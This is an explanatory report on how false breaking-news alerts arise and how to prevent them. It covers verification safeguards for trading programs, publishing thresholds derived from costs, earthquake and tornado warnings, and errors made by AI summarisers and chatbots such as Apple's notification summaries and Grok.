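Official accounts can also publish false news. In January 2024 hackers took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and falsely announced that the agency had approved funds that hold Bitcoin. Finance Magnates reported that Bitcoin rose as high as $47,897 before falling back. The regulator's website would have been a better place to confirm the decision, because the hackers did not control it. Fake posts can also spread without a hack. In October 2026 a screenshot circulated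 of a supposed Trump post about Ukraine's president and oil refineries. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that it was fabricated. A program can guard against such screenshots by looking for the post on the account itself.

The next safeguard applies to sources that normally publish the same report in several places, and it checks whether the report has appeared in the others. Suppose that when the AP tweets a real urgent story, the story appears on its wire within 30 seconds 95 percent of the time. A real story will then be missing from the wire after 30 seconds only 5 percent of the time, while a hacker's false one will almost always be missing. A missing story therefore divides the odds that the tweet is real by about 20, and a program that had put the probability at 95 percent should lower it to about 49 percent.

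This safeguard would have worked against the fake Bloomberg account if the program had looked for the story on Bloomberg's own service, but not against the other accounts that posted the picture. It would have helped with the tariff report only while CNBC was the only outlet reporting it. The Pentagon would normally announce a naval escort, so the program should also have given Wright's post less weight at first.

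Position limits cap losses when every other check fails. A fund that sold $10 million of shares near the bottom of the fall caused by the false AP headline, then bought them back after the recovery, would have lost nearly $100,000. If its program had traded at a tenth of normal size until it found a second independent source, the loss would have been under $10,000. With a true headline, the same limit would have given up nine tenths of the early gain.

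Small positions do less to protect the market as a whole, because a thousand programs can each sell a little at the same moment. Limits can even make prices less stable. Transport Topics reported that during the Iran war, rising volatility used up oil traders' risk allowances and forced many to trade less. With fewer people trading, each headline could move the price further.

Trading halts give people time to read and check a report. They would not have helped with the AP tweet. In 2013, trading in most US shares paused only after the price fell 10 percent in five minutes, and the large companies that Wang and colleagues named fell about 1 percent. The dip after the Pentagon picture was even smaller. Halts for the whole US stock market begin when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent, and they do not apply to rises such as the tariff rally. Oil futures have separate rules, so whether a halt would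 have helped on March 10 would have depended on the exchange's limit and on how much of the fall came after the post.

A halt must also cover every market where the same risk is traded. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden collapse in US share prices, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading but the New York Stock Exchange did not, according to *Designing a Socio-Technical Business Process for Analyzing Information Quality Requirements* (2020). Fast traders could keep trading elsewhere. Even a halt that works may come late, as Nasdaq's did for United's shares in 2008.

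Publishers can make the safeguards easier to apply by sending information about sources in separate data fields. If a field listed CNBC as the only origin of a tariff headline, a program would not have to infer this from the wording. A field for first-hand knowledge could have marked Wright's post as a claim about the Navy by an official outside it. The receiving firm could then keep its trades small until the fields listed two origins, at least one of them first-hand.

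## Deciding how long to wait before publishing

The publisher of an alert faces the same kind of choice as a trader with a doubtful headline, except that the gains and losses fall on more people. Suppose that sending a true alert now brings a benefit B, and sending a false one causes a loss L. If p is the probability that the report is true, publishing gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)L. The gain is larger when:

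p > L / (L + B)

The right-hand side is the publishing threshold. For a report that a well-known person has died, L might be nine times B, because readers lose little by hearing the news ten minutes later, while a false report can reach the person's family. The threshold is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. For a wildfire moving toward a town, B might be nine times L, because an early alert can save lives, while a false one leaves most people anxious for half an hour. The threshold is then 10 percent. Nine in ten reports that barely pass this lower threshold will be false, but the service's overall precision will be higher because many reports will be well above it.

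Nobody can measure B and L exactly, but only their ratio matters, and a rough estimate of it is often enough. If a false death report does five to 15 times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold stays between 83 and 94 percent. Publishers can easily overestimate B, which includes only what the alert adds to what readers would have learned anyway. If three other services will report the death within two minutes, B is the value of learning of it two minutes sooner.

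The formula also requires a true probability, and a program's score may not be one. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) tested eruption forecasts on past data from five volcanoes. For Whakaari, the New Zealand volcano that killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a $20 million loss, an average of $4 million per miss. At those costs, an alert should go out when the true probability of an eruption reaches about 0.5 / 4, or 12.5 percent. Yet the forecasts saved the most money with an alert threshold near 0.9, probably because the model's scores were much higher than the true probability. A news service should likewise check what share of past reports with a score of 0.9 were true before treating that score as a 90 percent probability.

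### What a delay can buy

The formula applies when the publisher must decide now, but it can usually wait for more evidence. Suppose a report of an explosion has an 80 percent chance of being true, and B is 10 and L is 20 on a common scale. The threshold is 67 percent, so publishing at once makes sense, with an average gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But a call to the fire department would settle the question in two minutes, and each minute of delay takes 1 off the value of a true alert. If the publisher calls first and sends the alert only when the report is true, the average gain is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so waiting is better even though the report had already passed the threshold.

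If d is the value that a true alert loses through the delay, waiting for a conclusive check pays when:

(1 − p) × L > p × d

The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent, here 4, and the right side is the expected harm from the delay, here 1.6. If each minute of delay caused a harm of 4 instead of 1, the right side would rise to 6.4 and the publisher should send the alert immediately.

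An imperfect check can still be worth the delay. If the call exposed only 90 percent of false reports and led the publisher to drop 5 percent of true ones, the average gain would be about 5.7, more than the 4 from publishing at once. A publisher has no reason to wait for evidence that could not change its decision.

### A test with two limits

Evidence usually arrives piece by piece, so the publisher has to decide after each piece whether to publish or wait. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a method for this kind of problem that let inspectors of military supplies stop testing a batch as soon as the results were clear enough. Wald's sequential test multiplies the likelihood ratios of the observations as they come in and compares the product with two limits. The tester accepts the claim if the product reaches the upper limit, rejects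 it if the product reaches the lower limit, and otherwise collects another observation.

The limits depend on how much error the tester will tolerate. If α is the chance of accepting a false claim and β the chance of rejecting a true one, they are approximately:

accept at (1 − β) / α or above; reject at β / (1 − α) or below

With α at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, when observations are independent and of the same kind, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

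A news service should not copy these limits directly, because they don't account for the base rate. If a report starts with odds of 1 to 100 and its evidence multiplies them by 90, it has only a 47 percent chance of being true. The service can avoid this problem by setting limits on the probability and deriving them from its costs. In the explosion example, suppose each two-minute check also costs 0.4 in staff time. Publishing without the check is then better only if the report is at least 89 percent likely to be true, and the check is worth making only if the report is at least 5 percent likely to be true. With these limits rounded, the service would publish reports at 90 percent or above, drop those below 5 percent, and hold the rest for checking.

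The table follows a hypothetical report of an explosion at a chemical plant under this rule.

| Minute | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of truth | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One post describes a blast | – | 1 to 4 | 20% | Hold |
| 1 | Original video from another street shows smoke | 6 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | Hold |
| 3 | The fire channel has carried no dispatch call | 0.5 | 0.75 to 1 | 43% | Hold |
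| 5 | The fire commander confirms an explosion | 40 | 30 to 1 | 97% | Publish |

If the commander had instead said that the plant was burning off gas as planned, a statement with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, the probability would have fallen below 4 percent and the system would have dropped the report. The calculation treats all the items as independent.

If no further evidence had arrived after the third minute, the report would have stayed at 43 percent. Wald's test can go on indefinitely, so a news service needs a deadline after which the software drops the report or hands it to an editor. The service should not publish just because it has waited a long time, since B shrinks as the news gets older while L stays about the same. When B has fallen from 10 to 5, the basic threshold has risen from 67 to 80 percent.

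### Earthquake warnings

Seismologists have calculated this trade-off in detail for earthquake warnings. A warning can arrive before the shaking because data travel faster than seismic waves, but the software has to send it while the earthquake is still growing. Large and small earthquakes start in the same way, so the software can't distinguish between them at first.

Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning an ideal system with no computing or transmission delays could give. They measured shaking as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity, with light shaking at about 2 percent and very strong shaking at about 20 percent. In one scenario, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and ruptures south toward San Francisco. This is close to the best case for a warning because the rupture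 takes so long to arrive.

| Send the alert when expected shaking reaches | Notice in San Francisco before that level arrives |
|---|---|
| 2% of g | 48 seconds |
| 5% of g | 33 seconds |
| 10% of g | 19 seconds |
| 20% of g | 8 seconds |

In one earthquake scenario, someone who wants a warning only of very strong shaking has to wait until 67 seconds after the rupture starts, because before then the earthquake is too small or too far away to justify one. A person who accepts alerts for light shaking gets far more notice, but will also receive many for earthquakes that never become dangerous. Twenty seconds into the scenario, the earthquake has reached magnitude 7 and the expected shaking in San Francisco is only 2 percent of g. Most real earthquakes that reached magnitude 7 would stop before reaching magnitude 8.

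A second study, *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019), examined the accuracy of an imaginary system with instant, perfect information about each earthquake's size and location. The system still made many mistakes, because the shaking at any one place commonly differs from the best prediction by a factor of two. The researchers simulated 10 million earthquakes across California for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 percent of g. They varied how probable damage had to be before the system sent an alert.

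To compare the results, they calculated how much of the preventable cost a user would save. With r as the cost of the damage divided by the cost of the protective action, their formula is equivalent to:

saving = recall × (1 − 1 / (r × precision))

The table applies the formula to two users. For one, the damage costs 100 times as much as the action, and for the other, only twice as much. The study gives most of the error rates and two of the savings, 28 and 80 percent. The remaining figures follow from the formula.

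| Alert when the chance of damage reaches | Damaging earthquakes missed | Alerts that are false | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 72% | 31% | 28% | 8% |
| 10% | 27% | 70% | 71% | −49% |
| 5% | about 16% | 79% | 80% | −116% |

The first user does best with the system that is wrong four times out of five, but that system would leave the second user worse off than having no warnings at all. Both results agree with the publishing threshold, L / (L + B). A false alert wastes the cost of the action (L), and a true one saves the damage minus that cost (B), so the threshold is the cost divided by the damage, or 1 / r. That is 1 percent for the first user and 50 percent for the second.

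The misses are so common at high thresholds because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones. Only a tiny share of small earthquakes shake a given place much harder than expected, but those few cause most of the damaging shaking a user will experience.

Getting under a desk takes a few seconds, so most people resemble the first user. USGS's *Earthquake early warning new study examines safety potentials and limits* lists other easy precautions, such as slowing trains, putting down saws and stepping back from warehouse racks. Minson and colleagues' hypothetical printing firm falls in between. It can spend $200 on stopping its presses to avoid a $1,000 jam, so it should act when the chance of a jam reaches 20 percent. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, so early warnings may not be much use to its operators. According to PreventionWeb's *California earthquake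 early-warning system will mean false alarms*, a system that gives people an excellent chance of a warning for the two strong earthquakes they face in a decade will probably also send them about four false warnings.

Tests with real recordings also support setting low alert thresholds. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (2025) replayed data from the February 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye through working warning software. The software could send its first alert for the magnitude 7.8 earthquake after about four seconds, but it underestimated the magnitude. When the researchers set it to alert for weak shaking, some places that later had strong or severe shaking would still have got up to 20 or 30 seconds' notice.

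News services should be careful about copying these thresholds. In both studies by Minson and colleagues, a false alert is one for a real earthquake that shook the user less than the damage level. The user may feel the earthquake, or can at least read about it afterwards. ShakeAlert's false warning in December 2025 was for an earthquake that never happened, and a news service could make the same kind of error by reporting an invented shooting. People may find that harder to forgive. The savings also depend on users continuing to take cover after many false alerts.

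### Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The evidence conflicts on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. Researchers have studied it most for tornadoes in the United States, where about three quarters of official warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. After adjusting for other differences, the study found that tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more when the ratio was one standard deviation higher. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter, so the study cannot confirm that people ignored warnings because of earlier false alarms.

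Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed about 800 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, completing the survey for each event within a month. Fewer people had taken protective action in counties with a higher official false-alarm ratio. Their estimate implies that each extra percentage point in the ratio lowered the odds of acting by about 2 percent, so a county with a ratio ten points higher would have odds about 18 percent lower.

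However, the residents did not seem to know how many false alarms they received. About 65 percent rated the frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although most areas had false alarm ratios above 50 percent, and people in counties with more false alarms did not reliably give higher ratings. Perhaps experience changes people's behaviour without their keeping count, or the counties differed in some way the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution" about the result.

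*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, did not find the effect. It matched answers from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States to five years of county records. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. But the average ratio was almost 90 percent, and about 30 percent of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so little variation between counties, the surveys could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also relied on people's memory of what they had done.

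Studies of people's beliefs about false alarms are also inconclusive. Lim and colleagues found that people who thought false alarms were frequent were slightly more likely to take action, possibly because people who shelter every time remember the wasted trips. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu in Japan, found that people who believed this were less likely to evacuate. As in the American surveys, residents' beliefs about the false alarm rate had no significant relationship with the actual rate.

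Experiments can avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls how many false alarms each person sees. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one by LeClerc and Joslyn, who varied the false alarm rate in a laboratory and recorded whether participants trusted the warnings and took the recommended precautions. PreventionWeb presented the results as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. But Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that a lower rate did not significantly improve compliance. The effect may therefore be real but too small for modest gains in accuracy to change compliance much.

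A single false alarm seems to do little damage. On October 26, 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people inside and outside the alert area, conducted soon afterwards. Most still wanted warnings and intended to follow them, although they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts.

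Repeated false alarms may be different. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren has gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that she would wait to find out whether the next siren was real, adding, "I just don't trust it anymore." This is only one person's account, but a warning would be useless if people waited to check it.

Raising the threshold is a risky way to protect trust, because missed events damage it too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of error to lower trust in the US National Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future tornado warnings. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) lists two remedies besides a higher trigger level: stating the uncertainty openly and explaining why a false alarm happened. Explaining false alarms is consistent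 with the assessment in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2026) that they generally do not reduce people's response if people understand the basis for the warning.

A publisher can account for the cry-wolf effect by adding its harm to L. In the wildfire example, L was 1 and B was 9, which gave a threshold of 10 percent. If a false alert does as much harm by weakening later responses as it does on the day, L rises to 2 and the threshold to 18 percent. If the later harm is five times the harm on the day, L is 6 and the threshold is 40 percent. So even a strong cry-wolf effect would not justify waiting for near certainty about an approaching fire.

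The effect is probably larger for news apps than for tornado warnings, because someone annoyed by an app can turn off its notifications in seconds and will then miss every true alert as well. True but trivial alerts can have the same result. In Pacific Standard's *Advice for Emergency Alert Systems*, Daphne Kopel, who led a survey of students about campus alerts, warned that a system loses its users' trust if it sends messages about every misplaced backpack. A crime app could likewise lose its audience by reporting every minor disturbance.

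### Who gains and who pays

The publishing threshold is based on everyone's gains and losses, but a publisher acting in its own interest considers only its own. In the death example, a true report was worth 1 unit and a false one did 9 units of harm, so the threshold was 90 percent. If the publisher keeps the whole benefit, in readers and reputation, but bears only 1 unit of the harm, in embarrassment, its private threshold is 50 percent. The family and the misled readers bear the other 8 units. Similarly, dispatchers have to answer the calls when a crime app reports a shooting that didn't happen, and people who traded at the wrong price bear the losses from a false financial headline.

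*Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) analyses these incentives with a mathematical model in which news outlets gain from reporting before their competitors and from being credible to readers. Errors happen when an outlet reports a story without evidence in the hope that it is true. Competition increases these errors, but an outlet with no competitors also makes them because it cannot commit in advance to publishing only what it has evidence for. The model shows how such errors can arise but does not estimate how often they do.

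A publisher can commit to a threshold for publishing before an event, based on an estimate of the harm to everyone, and log every exception. Judging staff on speed alone would undermine this rule. If staff can earn a bonus for beating competitors by a minute, the publisher should at least withhold it when the alert turns out to be false.

Public warning agencies, by contrast, can be too cautious. An earthquake warning mostly benefits the people who take cover, but the agency gets the blame if the warning is false. Within a week of ShakeAlert's error, Mullin and colleagues sent a letter asking what criteria the agency uses to decide when to alert the public. The question is reasonable, but an agency that expects such letters after every false alert may set its threshold too high.

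Recipients also differ in how probable an event must be before they should act on a report of it. The owner of a train line and the operator of a reactor should use different thresholds, and so should two funds with different trading costs. When the recipient is a program, the publisher can send the estimated probability with the report and let each client apply its own threshold. Phone notifications don't usually offer that choice, so the publisher has to set one threshold for a large group of people.

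### Alerting a few people first

A publisher can also alert its own staff before it alerts the public. A false report takes perhaps a minute of an editor's time, so the system can send these internal alerts at 10 percent confidence or even lower. This saves time only if someone is on duty, and the editor's review adds its own delay.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's earthquake warning system typically alerts the districts closest to the epicentre first, then adds more distant ones if the estimated magnitude and affected area grow. The nearest people have the least time to react and usually face the strongest shaking, so B is highest for them.

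The same approach would have helped in the chemical plant example. For people within a kilometre, who may need to close their windows against toxic smoke, B might be twice L, which gives a threshold of 33 percent. For the rest of the city, the threshold would stay at 90 percent. The system would have alerted an editor at once, when the probability was 20 percent. It would have alerted the neighbours after one minute, when the probability reached 60 percent, which is four minutes earlier than under the single rule. The rest of the city would have waited until the fifth minute.

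Sending an unconfirmed alert only to people nearby works best when the recommended action is easy and safe. A false alert about a gunman can cause a crush at the exits of a shopping centre, so an error also does the most harm nearby. Local alerts can spread too, because people share screenshots and another service may send the alert to the whole country without mentioning that the publisher had limited it to a few streets. The software should therefore mark the alert as local and unconfirmed in its data fields and, if the report proves false, send a correction to everyone who received the alert.

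### Thresholds for different events

The following thresholds are judgements, based on the costs and evidence discussed so far, and a publisher should adjust them to its own audience.

| Event | Value of a minute | Harm of a false alert | Threshold | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Almost the entire value, since a warning lasts seconds | Low if people take cover, high if they halt costly equipment | 10% or less for damaging shaking | Several sensors that do not share a possible fault |
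| Shooting | High within a few streets, low elsewhere | Panic, calls to dispatchers, armed police at the wrong place | 50% nearby, 90% elsewhere | A dispatch call with an address, plus a witness or later radio traffic |
| Explosion | High if smoke or gas is spreading | Panic, sudden market losses | 33% nearby, 90% elsewhere | Original video or separate witnesses nearby; fire department for a wider alert |
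| Death | Close to none | Distress to family, lasting damage to the person | Above 90% | The family or an official with direct knowledge |
| Company news | High for traders, low for others | Losses for people who trade on it | 95% or more | The company's own release or filing |

The low threshold for earthquakes applies to the strength of the shaking. The system should be much surer that an earthquake is happening at all, which is why it requires detections from several sensors. A publisher that sent alerts when there was only a 10 percent chance that its seismometers were working properly would soon lose users.

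Company news has a high threshold even though traders value every second, because the decisive evidence is usually quick to obtain. If a program can find the company's own release in half a second, the delay does little harm, so it makes sense to wait even when the headline is already very likely to be true. Some important business news, such as a leak about merger talks, has no release to check. A service that covers leaks needs a separate rule for them, with a longer deadline and a person to judge the source.

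The threshold for shootings is the hardest to set. Someone near a gunman may need an alert more urgently than anyone except a person about to feel an earthquake, but false alerts are also most common for shootings. In the earlier example of a police-radio app, a flagged clip has only a 16 percent chance of describing a real shooting. To reach 50 percent, the system needs further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 5. The second transcription in that example has a ratio of about 4.5, which is almost enough. One further independent sign, such as a second unit reporting shots at the same address, would normally be enough for a local alert, and it often comes within a minute or two of the first call.

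## Writing headlines, summaries and answers that do not change the facts

A report that has passed its publishing threshold can still become a false alert when software writes it up. A language model writes by predicting a likely next word, and a likely sentence can differ from its source in one important detail. Shortening adds to the risk because the model drops words, and small words are often essential to the meaning. "Court issues arrest warrant for prime minister" and "Prime minister arrested" share most of their main words, but the second reports something that hasn't happened.

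### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024 Apple released a feature in Britain that uses a language model to condense the alerts waiting on an iPhone into one message. That week, some users of the BBC News app received a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was in custody accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

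The same article described an error from November 21, when a summary of three New York Times alerts included "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist at ProPublica, an investigative news site, drew attention to the summary, but the BBC could not verify the screenshot of it.

Two more false summaries appeared on January 3, 2025. In one, BBC News readers read that the darts player Luke Littler had won the PDC World Championship, when he had only won a semi-final. He won the final that evening, after the alert went out. In the other, BBC Sport readers read that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* linked this error to a story about a different player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva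 of Brazil.

Apple's software also dropped qualifiers. For example, one summary called an anti-vaccine lawyer a "vaccine lawyer", according to the Pixel Envy blog post *BBC Complains to Apple Over Misleading Shooting Headline*.

| Summary | What the story reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mangione shot himself | Mangione was accused of murdering Thompson | Who was shot |
| Netanyahu arrested | A court issued an arrest warrant | A possible result became a completed one |
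| Littler won the championship | Littler won the semi-final | One stage became the whole contest |
| Nadal came out as gay | Reis da Silva spoke about being gay | The person |
| Vaccine lawyer | Anti-vaccine lawyer | The meaning of a description |

The summary that misnamed Nadal also correctly reported that Littler was about to play Michael van Gerwen in the final. So the software described the darts news accurately on one phone and wrongly on another, probably because each phone had different alerts to condense. BBC News noted that most people's summaries are likely to be unique, so an editor has no single text to approve. In *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the software developer Willison (2024) argued that it was irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. But Willison understood that Apple's model ran on the phone itself,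 where no editor could read a summary before the user did.

Each summary appeared beside the news organisation's logo, with an icon marking it as a grouped notification. A reader could easily mistake Apple's wording for the BBC's. MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* reported that the feature was on by default. Many people who saw the summaries had therefore never chosen to receive them.

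The BBC complained in December, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple first responded in January, promising an update that would make clear when AI had written a summary. About a week later, it suspended the summaries for all news and entertainment apps, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors*. The suspension came with test versions of iOS 18.3, the next iPhone software update. For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, added a warning about mistakes and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*.

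BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep the alerts off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No summariser or human headline writer could meet that standard. A maximum error rate, tested on real alerts before release, would have been a more useful condition. Apple has not said how many complaints it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the known errors were one summary in a thousand or one in a million.

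Apple's news summaries returned in September 2025 with iOS 26. Users who turn them on now see a warning in red text, and each summarised news notification has the footer "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". Apple has explained little about what it changed in the model. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* describes noticing about one inaccurate summary a week under iOS 18 and recalling none since the feature returned. It also found no reports of new controversies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a user only notices a wrong summary after reading the original story.

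### Invented events and false sources

Apple's software distorted true stories, but on Christmas Eve 2023 NewsBreak, a free American news app with over 50 million monthly users, published a story about a killing that never happened. Its headline began "Christmas Day Tragedy Strikes Bridgeton, New Jersey". New Jersey 101.5 reported that the story described a resident found dead with several gunshot wounds at a home on West Broad Street and claimed that the county prosecutor was investigating. Bridgeton's police called the story "entirely false" on December 27, and NewsBreak removed it the next day.

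NewsBreak told Reuters that the false information came from the original publisher, a website called findplace.xyz. The site's operators did not answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whose software produced the false story. NewsBreak could still have caught the error. According to the dates in Reuters' *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*, the app published the story on December 24, although the killing it described was supposed to have happened on Christmas Day. A check that rejects any event dated in the future would have stopped this story, as it would have stopped the 1925 earthquake report. A call to the prosecutor's office would have taken a few minutes longer and could also have exposed the error.

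Reuters counted at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI tools had affected local communities. The count also covers copied articles and stories under invented bylines, so it does not give an error rate. A Colorado food bank had to turn people away three times because NewsBreak had published the wrong distribution times. A charity in Pennsylvania complained about two stories advertising a nonexistent 24-hour foot-care clinic for homeless people. NewsBreak said the errors came from incorrect information on some of the charities' own web pages. If that is right, the software may have summarised its sources faithfully and still misled readers.

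Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, made a similar error in April 2024. X had just relaunched its page of trending stories with headlines and summaries written by Grok. On April 4 the page carried the headline "Iran Strikes Tel Aviv with Heavy Missiles", although Iran had not attacked. Mashable's *Elon Musk's X pushed a fake headline about Iran attacking Israel* (2024) found that many accounts with paid check marks had been posting the same copied text and a video of explosions. The video showed a Ukrainian strike on Sevastopol, in Crimea, according to a report carried by Nordot.

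Mashable inferred from X's description of the feature that X's software had treated the surge of posts as a story and that Grok had then written a headline for it. A program that counted original sources instead of posts would have found only one, because the posts copied the same text. A plausibility test would have helped less, because Israel had bombed Iran's embassy compound in Syria days earlier and many people expected Iran to retaliate. Editors at Twitter used to write the context for trending topics, but Elon Musk laid them off after buying the company, now called X, in 2022.

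Within hours of President Biden's withdrawal from the US election that summer, Grok again produced false headlines, this time that Kamala Harris would be ineligible for the ballot in several states, according to a letter from Minnesota's secretary of state that DW described.

Software can also repeat a joke as fact. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, suggested using non-toxic glue to keep cheese on pizza and reported that geologists recommend eating a rock a day. The glue suggestion came from an old joke on the forum Reddit, and the rock advice came from the satirical site The Onion. Tracing each claim to its source, as Reuters Tracer did, would probably have caught the rock advice but would have helped little with the glue suggestion, because most of Reddit is not satire and jokes there are seldom labeled.

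### Asking a chatbot about an event in progress

A chatbot's training data ends before a breaking event begins, so the chatbot depends on what a web search returns at the time. Early on, the results may contain little except the rumour the user is asking about. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in its June 2025 audit that reliable information about breaking events was often scarcer than false claims or slower to appear.

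People who want to spread a false claim can fill the gap. In 2024, a pro-Russian network called Pravda published 3.6 million articles that spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. That is an average of more than 17,000 articles per claim, and a search engine might return each one as a separate result.

Published fact-checks seem to help models reject false narratives. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, in which models rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76 percent of the others. The fact-checks may not account for the whole difference, because the narratives that fact-checkers choose may be easier to recognise as false. There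 are usually no fact-checks in the first minutes of an event.

Corrections do not always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after the charity had written about that content and those claims.

A model may also fill gaps with facts that used to be true. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the charity Full Fact, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures or policies as current. The questions covered slow-moving subjects such as voter identification, whereas a casualty figure can be out of date within ten minutes during a shooting.

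#### Verdicts on pictures and video

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, many X users asked Grok whether particular posts were true. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) identified about 130,000 Grok posts on the conflict and examined a few cases. One was an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which the poster presented as Tel Aviv's. The video got 6.8 million views, and users asked Grok about it 353 times.

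Grok gave 312 answers about the video and contradicted itself, sometimes within the same minute. Before X attached a community note (a correction written by users), 31 percent of the answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other answers placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited words that were not in the video. Some connected the damage to a real missile attack on the airport six weeks earlier.

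The note appeared at about 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later answers still treated the footage as real. Grok's answers seem to have depended heavily on whether someone else had already debunked the video.

DFRLab also found that Grok cited accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to support its verdict that a fake video of collapsing buildings was real. The reports were evidence that Iran had struck Israel, but not that the video showed a strike. A system that judges footage needs evidence about the footage itself, such as the first upload or a match with known buildings.

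Chatbots can also reject real footage. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, Grok wrongly described a video of a bystander disarming an attacker as old, according to Startup Daily. It also described a wounded victim's injuries as staged, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, and gave the wrong name for the bystander. Anyone who believes such an error misses a real event, and the error may be harder to notice than a false alert.

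The charity Full Fact found similar problems with Google's image search. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, it searched for stills from misleading videos it had already checked. The AI overviews failed to recognise the fakes or made other false claims for at least ten of the clips, and the answers changed when Full Fact repeated a search. Spot checks are therefore unreliable, because a tester who gets one correct answer learns little about what the next user will see.

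### What the audits measured

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the largest audit of AI assistants' answers to news questions. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing, such as a missing or wrong attribution, was the most common problem and affected 31 percent. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated facts, affected 20 percent.

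The 20 percent figure is the most relevant to false alerts, because an answer that credits the wrong outlet can still be true. The graders worked for news organisations, which have a stake in how assistants use their reporting. Any bias would probably affect the sourcing grades more than the accuracy grades, because a wrong date or an invented quotation is an error no matter who checks it.

NewsGuard measures only whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating online. Some of its prompts are neutral questions, some are worded as if the claim were true, and some imitate a person trying to produce propaganda. NewsGuard defends this mix as realistic, but its percentages do not show how often an ordinary question gets a false answer.

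| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EBU, October 2025 | Over 3,000 answers from four assistants | 20% had major accuracy problems |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Ten chatbots, false claims in the news | 35% of answers repeated the claim |
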